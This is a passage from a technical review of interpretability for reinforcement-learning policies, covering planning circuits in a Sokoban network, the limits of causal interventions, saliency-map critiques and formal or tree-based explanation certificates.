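| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
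| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The grid next-action channels mark the coming move at the agent's square. The pooled channels spread this mark over the whole board, where the output layers read it. Their near-perfect scores confirm the labels but provide little evidence about planning, because these channels come just before the action. The box-movement score is more informative. Agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included steps where it was pushing one. The probe figures are best-case results from the hardest levels, so the comparison is only approximate.

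The path channels also explain how the network can store two moves for the same square. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. If one box must move right across a square and another must later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the second move. Once the first box has passed, the second move appears in a short-term channel.

### How a plan grows and how dead ends disappear

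Since each path channel has a direction, the weights between channels show how the network builds a route. The first layers that process the image start the route at both ends by marking squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights, called plan extension kernels, then copy each mark to the neighbouring square.

Suppose a box must move right through seven squares to reach a target. The network starts by marking the first and last of these squares. Each update then extends the marks by one square from each end, so the whole route is marked after three updates. Extending the route from the box alone would take six. Separate kernels handle turns, but they are weaker, so routes go straight where possible.

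The same kernels remove dead ends. A wall produces a negative value, and the kernels copy negative values along a route as well as positive ones. In one 20-by-20 level, the route growing backwards from the target went straight past a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative value travelled back along the route and weakened it until the other branch at the junction replaced it. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Forcing that value to be positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, such as competition between routes.

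Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a slight advantage grows until only one direction remains. This competition decides which route the agent takes. The 2024 study found no evidence that the network keeps several plans at once and chooses between them, but the later study shows two routes active together. Both stay active if the researchers remove the weights through which they compete.

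The network normally chooses the shorter route because it connects to the target sooner, not because the network compares lengths. The researchers started it with two partial routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, which arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one.

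### Larger boards

If this account is right, it should predict how to make the network plan further. The network's output layers accept only the 10-by-10 boards used in training, so the researchers replaced those layers with a probe that reads the next action from the last layer. The probe agrees with the original output 77.9% of the time. With the probe, the network solves a 20-by-20 level but fails on a 40-by-40 version, where the stored route fades after 10 to 15 squares.

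In a simplified picture, if each extension kept 85% of the activation, only 9% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the fraction kept at each extension to 1.02, so the route would no longer fade. The researchers scaled the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining, and the network solved the 40-by-40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix attributes that success to 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, with erratic activations. The same change let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 instead of 15 by 15.

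This result supports the account more strongly than another edit on familiar levels would, because the account predicts behaviour on boards unlike those in training. Scaling only the path channels' weights worked less well, so the result does not show that these weights alone are responsible for the success.

### What the edits leave open

An edit can create a hidden state that no history produces, such as (0, 0) in the braking example. The policy's action there may reveal nothing about how it decides on the road. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching creates such states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Such a state is harmless if later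 layers ignore the difference. But it can activate a pathway the network never normally uses and still produce the expected action.

Distance from natural states does not reliably reveal this problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, in four language models. They then tried to identify which of the edits that produced the expected answer depended on a planted pathway. On a task about pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance for every model. Liu and Chen also tested whether an edit still works when later units may take only values that occur in natural runs with the same output. This test identified the wrong mechanism well when individual units left their usual range, but not reliably when only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits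 depended on units outside their usual range, so the problem may be rare in practice. The Sokoban studies report no comparable test for their edits.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the hidden state. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) tested a language model that feeds its hidden states back into itself. Setting these states to zero lowered accuracy by 66.7 percentage points, while replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by only 9.5. Most of the drop from zeroing therefore seems to come from the unusual input rather than the lost information. Recomputing the erased Sokoban channels makes this problem less likely, but the team did not compare it with a random replacement.

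The account of the Sokoban network is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues leave 21 channels unlabelled, and they cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

Finally, each intervention score is an average over sampled steps. Even with a score of 99.7% and independent failures, an edit applied at every step of a 120-step episode would fail at least once in about 30% of episodes. The score also does not bound the failure rate on levels unlike those in the sample.

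### Other agents in games

The main findings do not depend on a single training run. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and extension weights in four more DRC networks, using an automatic method that agreed only moderately with their manual labels. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied their probes to other recurrent Sokoban networks and decoded a more complete initial plan from a four-layer model than from a two-layer one.

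*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies policies that navigate mazes and play video games. Randomizing the few memory dimensions most closely aligned with behaviour removed the policy's advantage in navigation, even though most of the memory was intact. The experiment locates the important information but does not decode a route from it.

In Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained by playing against itself, a plan can causally affect the chosen move without determining it. Researchers studied the program's move-choosing network without its usual search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) patched activations one square at a time and found that the destination square of the player's following move, two half-moves later, had an unusually large effect on the current move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the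 learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the seventh half-move, where probes are much less accurate but still better than chance. Probes also found information about the opponent's replies, but patching showed no significant direct effect from it.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles that the network solves in an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its output. Its look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, and patching it still affects the probability of the correct move. Late layers then replace the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. An engineer who had read only the intermediate plan would have mispredicted the network's move in every one of these puzzles.

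### Beyond grids and board games

There is less evidence outside games. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) studied three networks that build a delivery route one stop at a time. In one of them, LEHD, probes predicted the stop two steps ahead with about 80% accuracy and found useful information about stops up to four or five steps ahead. The researchers then strengthened the activations of later stops on an alternative route, without changing those of the two candidates for the next stop. This shifted LEHD's preference towards the alternative. Random vectors did not have this effect.

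However, LEHD learned from example solutions. The two networks trained by reinforcement learning, AM and POMO, contained little readable information beyond the next stop and mostly followed a fixed geometric pattern. The training method may not explain this difference, because LEHD also has a different architecture, with most of its layers in the part that chooses each stop.

Most of this work on robots concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements and usually learn from demonstrations. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) trains probes to predict how the scene will change, because the future scene itself looks almost the same as the present one and would be too easy to predict. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes decoded the link between instruction and scene with over 99% accuracy, so the paper attributes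 the fault it investigated to a later part of the model, the part that produces actions.

Interventions also work on real robots. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) changed a physical robot arm's movements by activating a few units associated with words such as "up" and "slow". *RoboIRS* (2026) adds a steering vector between a robot policy's layers without retraining the policy, and describes several other recent methods of this kind. These edits mainly control properties such as speed and height. None of these studies decodes and then redirects a sequence of future actions as long as the Sokoban agent's.

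## Explanations that can be checked

The Sokoban researchers tested their explanation of the network by editing the network. Many explanations of agents that play from images come with no such test. A common kind is the saliency map, a heat map that marks the pixels with the most influence on the decision. Some methods compute it from the network's derivatives, while others blur or cover part of the image and measure how much the output changes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 32 saliency methods.

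*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims based on saliency maps about Atari agents. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. The paper then tested three such explanations by changing the game's state.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. An agent's saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. If they do, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. When the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel was. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Altering the score changed the agent's reward, usually because the agent died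 earlier, but hardly changed the score's saliency. Nearby enemies also seemed more salient than distant ones, but moving an enemy closer had almost no effect on its saliency.

These tests undermine people's interpretations of the saliency maps, but they don't establish what the agents do, because the Breakout test measured saliency and not where the agent aimed the ball. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

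According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically produce maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. However, measurements are now more common. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) compares the faithfulness of a learned saliency method with that of five others in six environments. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that two kinds of map for a Minecraft agent pass standard sanity checks, which test whether a map changes when the network's weights or training data are randomized. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but not that a particular interpretation of it is correct. One of these maps highlighted several inventory slots when the inventory was empty.

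*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) addresses the lack of a known right answer for judging explanations by rebuilding the Atari console as a differentiable program. The program reproduces the reference emulator's memory and screen exactly for 64 games. Researchers can now check a gradient-based explanation of the console against its known mechanism, but the mechanism of a network that plays the games remains unknown.

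### The parts of an explanation certificate

Suppose someone explains that the braking car brakes hard because the obstacle is less than 20 metres away. An explanation certificate would have to turn this into four things:

- A claim about the policy, for example that the command is at least 0.8 at every distance below 20 metres. The word "because" adds a second claim, that the command would be lower farther away.
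- The states covered, such as all speeds between 10 and 15 m/s.
- A bound on how often, or by how much, the policy departs from the claim in those states. For a proved claim this is zero.
- Evidence, and a procedure that can check it.

The methods below follow no common standard for such statements. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) write that explainable reinforcement learning lacks even shared evaluation metrics. The general Co-12 framework lists twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness and completeness, but Veronese et al. note that it focuses on methods that score input features.

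### Three explanations of one decision

A robot moves on a grid with four columns and three rows. Its battery is either charged or low, so there are 24 states. The table shows its policy, which is the same in every row of the grid.

| Battery | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | right | right | right | up |
| Low | left | left | left | left |

The robot is in column 2, row 1, with a charged battery, and moves right. A move to the next column or row, or a change of battery level, counts as one step. This decision has three possible explanations.

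The robustness region contains every state connected to the current one by a series of single steps along which the action stays the same. Here it consists of the nine states with a charged battery in columns 1 to 3 of all rows.

The minimal counterfactual is the smallest change that alters the action. Here it is a change to low battery, which is one step away. A change to column 4 would also alter the action, but it is two steps away.

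A feature set is sufficient if keeping its features at their current values forces the action, whatever values the other features take. The column and the battery together are sufficient, because the row never matters. Neither is sufficient alone, since a charged robot in column 4 moves up and a robot with a low battery moves left.

All three explanations are correct, but they are easy to misread. The minimal counterfactual mentions only the battery, so someone who sees only that explanation might conclude that the column is irrelevant. The sufficient set includes the column but guarantees the action in only three states, while the region contains nine.

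### Searching every nearby state

STACHE, the exhaustive search by Elashkin and Grumberg, computes the first two explanations. It needs only a deterministic policy that it can run and a list of discrete features. The distance between states is the sum of the changes in numerical features, plus 1 for each categorical feature that changes.

STACHE starts its search from the current state and visits other states in order of distance. If the policy takes the same action in a state as in the current state, STACHE adds that state to the region and its neighbours to the queue. If the action differs, STACHE records the state as a counterfactual and does not search beyond it. The nearest recorded states are the minimal counterfactuals.

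This takes one run of the policy for every state in the region and on its border, which for the robot is 21 of the 24 states. A shorter version stops after finding all the minimal counterfactuals, which takes five runs here. Neither version visits column 4 with a low battery. If the policy had a fault there and moved right in row 3, the search would miss it. That state would not belong to the region, because the policy takes a different action in all its neighbours.

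Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on a taxi game with 500 states. In one state, a half-trained policy drove away from the passenger, and its region contained only that state. The fully trained policy drove the right way, and its region contained 125 states. A larger region is not always better. When the taxi should pick up a passenger, the trained policy's region contained only three states, because picking up is right in very few situations.

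The three pickup states differ only in the destination, which the paper describes as irrelevant to whether a pickup is allowed. But the game has four destinations, so the policy must choose a different action for the fourth. That destination is probably the passenger's current location, which would mean that the ride is already over. A feature set sufficient for all 500 states would therefore have to include the destination. One that only had to be sufficient for states that occur during a ride might not, so a certificate has to include the set of states it covers.

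Within its limits, STACHE comes close to a complete explanation certificate, because the region is exact and anyone can check it by running the policy on the listed states. The method is difficult to apply when a state has many neighbours. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 2,000 neighbours that differ by one brightness level in one pixel, and about 2.1 million images are two such steps away.

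### Features that force a decision

A verifier can find sufficient feature sets without listing states. It fixes some features at their current values, frees the rest and searches for an input that changes the action. If none exists, the fixed features are sufficient. A simple algorithm starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the robot, it can free the row but must keep the column and the battery fixed.

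The result is minimal, so no feature in it can be dropped, but trying the features in a different order might have given a smaller set. To find the smallest sufficient set, a solver can use contrastive sets, which are sets of features that can alter the action when changed. For the robot, the minimal contrastive sets are the column alone and the battery alone. Every sufficient set must include at least one feature from each contrastive set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest sufficient set.

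*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several steps. Suppose the robot starts in column 1 and moves right twice. Explaining each step separately gives four features, the column and the battery at each step. But the first column and the first move determine the second column, so three features are enough. The battery is needed at both steps because it could run low in between.

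Unrolling the network over all the steps would account for links between steps, but it makes the queries large. The incremental method of Bassan and colleagues instead goes through the steps in order. The features it has already fixed guarantee the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network, plus the rules for how states change.

The experiments used agents with eight inputs in a grid world, over 931 runs of up to 14 steps. Explaining each step separately took about a second per run and gave explanations with 34 features on average. The incremental method was just as fast and averaged 18 features. Unrolling took about five minutes. A fourth method, which works backwards from contrastive sets, found the smallest explanations, with seven features on average. It took 39 seconds and finished on 99.7% of the runs. In one run of eight steps, five of the 64 feature values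 forced the whole path: part of the agent's location at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step. Popular methods without a verifier were faster at scale but often returned sets that were not sufficient.

The half of such a certificate showing that no feature can be dropped is easy to check, because the verifier supplies, for each feature, one input that changes an action once that feature is free. The other half, sufficiency, is a claim that no counterexample exists, so it requires a written proof. The freed features may also take values that never occur together in practice, in which case the explanation is still correct but may be longer than necessary.

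### A tree in place of the network

Another approach replaces the network with a simpler model. VIPER, a 2018 method that Veronese and colleagues summarize, extracts a decision tree from a trained network. A decision tree reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, so a verifier can examine it one branch at a time. The robot needs only two tests. If its battery is low, it moves left; otherwise, it moves up in column 4 and right everywhere else.

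Suppose the network has the fault described earlier and moves right in column 4, row 3, with a low battery. The tree still matches the network in 23 of 24 states. A verifier that analyses only the tree can prove that the tree always moves left when the battery is low, but this proof does not cover the network, for which the statement is false.

Even rare disagreements between the tree and the network add up over a long episode. A developer can either deploy the tree itself, as with the finite-state controllers extracted from recurrent policies, or prove that the two agree. Each branch of the tree covers a set of inputs and gives one action, so a network verifier can check whether the network ever chooses a different action for those inputs. This reduces the missing bound on disagreement to a series of single-decision properties, which have the same limits on network size as other properties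 of that kind.

### Explaining what a shield forbids

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use trees to explain a shield, a safety layer that blocks actions whose risk is too high and lets the policy choose among the rest. They compute the shield from a known Markov decision process, using a model checker to calculate the risk of every action in every state.

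The explanation has three levels. The first tree sorts states into safe (all actions allowed), critical (some allowed), dangerous (every action too risky, but no violation yet) and unsafe. The second gives the allowed actions for the current group of states. In one example, braking is the only action allowed for a car because the obstacle is less than five metres away. The third level is a tree of the possible outcomes of a forbidden action.

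The first two levels match the shield in every state, unlike a tree that imitates sampled decisions. They are also much smaller than the shield. For a highway with three lanes and variable speed, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries. A single tree that matches it exactly has 555 nodes, while the first-level tree has 57 and the second-level trees have 45 on average. The trees are this small partly because the designers supply features such as the distance to the nearest vehicle.

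The third level contains evidence that a person can check. On a slippery grid with holes, the shield blocks any action with a risk above 7.5%. For one blocked move, the tree lists paths that end in a hole, and their probabilities add up to 8%. A reader can confirm this by multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results. In these paths, the agent takes the safest available action after the blocked one, but the reader must still rely on the model checker's calculation of which actions are safest.

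None of this explains the neural policy. If the shield allows both braking and changing lanes, the trees do not explain why the policy chose to brake. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

### Rules and causes learned from episodes

When no exact model exists, an explanation can be learned from recorded behaviour. Veronese and colleagues convert recorded states into logical facts and search for the shortest rules that reproduce the agent's actions. In a warehouse task, one rule is that the robot moves forward if it carries nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

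Such rules are easy to read, but they cover only part of the behaviour. The activation rate measures how often the rules derive the action that the agent took. In the warehouse it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. For each action, the rate counts only the steps at which the agent took that action, so a rule that recommended "forward" in every state would score 100% for "forward". A bound on disagreement would also have to include the steps at which the agent did something else.

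In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain why whole episodes succeed or fail. They add a small random shift to every action and record the total reward. They then learn to summarize all of an episode's states and actions in a single number, the cause, from which a simple model predicts the reward. The summary should be consistent under intervention, meaning that shifting the actions and then summarizing the episode should give the same distribution as summarizing first and then shifting the cause.

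For a class of models with additive noise, Kekić and colleagues prove that if an exactly consistent summary exists, it is unique up to scale and offset, so an engineer would not have to choose between rival explanations. For real policies, however, training produces summaries that are only approximately consistent. The proof does not cover these, and the paper gives no bound on the remaining error.

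Individual findings can still be tested. The summary for a policy that swings a pendulum upright indicated that the policy does better when it swings clockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Comparing the average rewards for the two starting sides confirmed this. The summary for a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis indicated trouble with balls that bounce close to the net or fly towards the table's outer edge, and the positions of 400 missed balls fit that pattern.

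Users can also search recordings of an agent to answer questions about its behaviour. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets them describe a behaviour through menus, translates the description into temporal logic and matches it against a library of clips. A user might search for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. A matching clip proves that the agent can behave this way. If no clip matches, the agent may still be capable of the behaviour, because the library may not include an example.

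### When the policy acts on a learned code

All these explanations rely on named features, such as a column or a distance. A policy that uses a camera may instead act on a latent code with hundreds of unnamed entries.

Claims that the action stays the same carry over best from codes to images. If the policy acts only on the code and takes the same action throughout a region of codes, it takes that action for every image that the encoder maps into the region. The fiber defect does not affect these claims, because it concerns differences in safety between states with the same code. However, the explanation must use the policy's own encoder, because a separately trained world model may give the same code to two images that the policy treats differently.

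The minimal counterfactual does not carry over to the code because the smallest change depends on how the code scales its entries, as it does for generated counterfactuals. If a developer multiplies one entry by ten and divides the corresponding weights in the next layer by ten, the policy behaves exactly as before, but the search may report a different change. The robustness region in a continuous code still contains the same images after this rescaling, although its measured size changes.

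Rescaling the features does not change which sets of them are sufficient, but mixing them can. If the action depends only on $z_1$, the first of two entries, an equivalent network could store $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ instead. Neither number alone determines $z_1$, so the smallest sufficient set grows from one entry to two even though the behaviour is unchanged. The freed entries may also form combinations that no image produces, as with the memory of a recurrent policy.

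Even an exact decision tree over code entries would be unreadable if nobody knew what the entries meant. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) try to name these entries. For a policy that makes one aircraft follow another, they train an encoder that turns the policy's last hidden layer into one vector per concept, such as "climb" or "dive". A new output layer computes the action from these vectors alone, and training penalizes any effect of a concept that is absent. They specify that the measured effects run from concepts to actions inside this added network, and they make no claim about the path from the original inputs. As with an extracted tree, a developer who wants the explanation to hold would have to deploy the new network or bound how far it disagrees with the old one.
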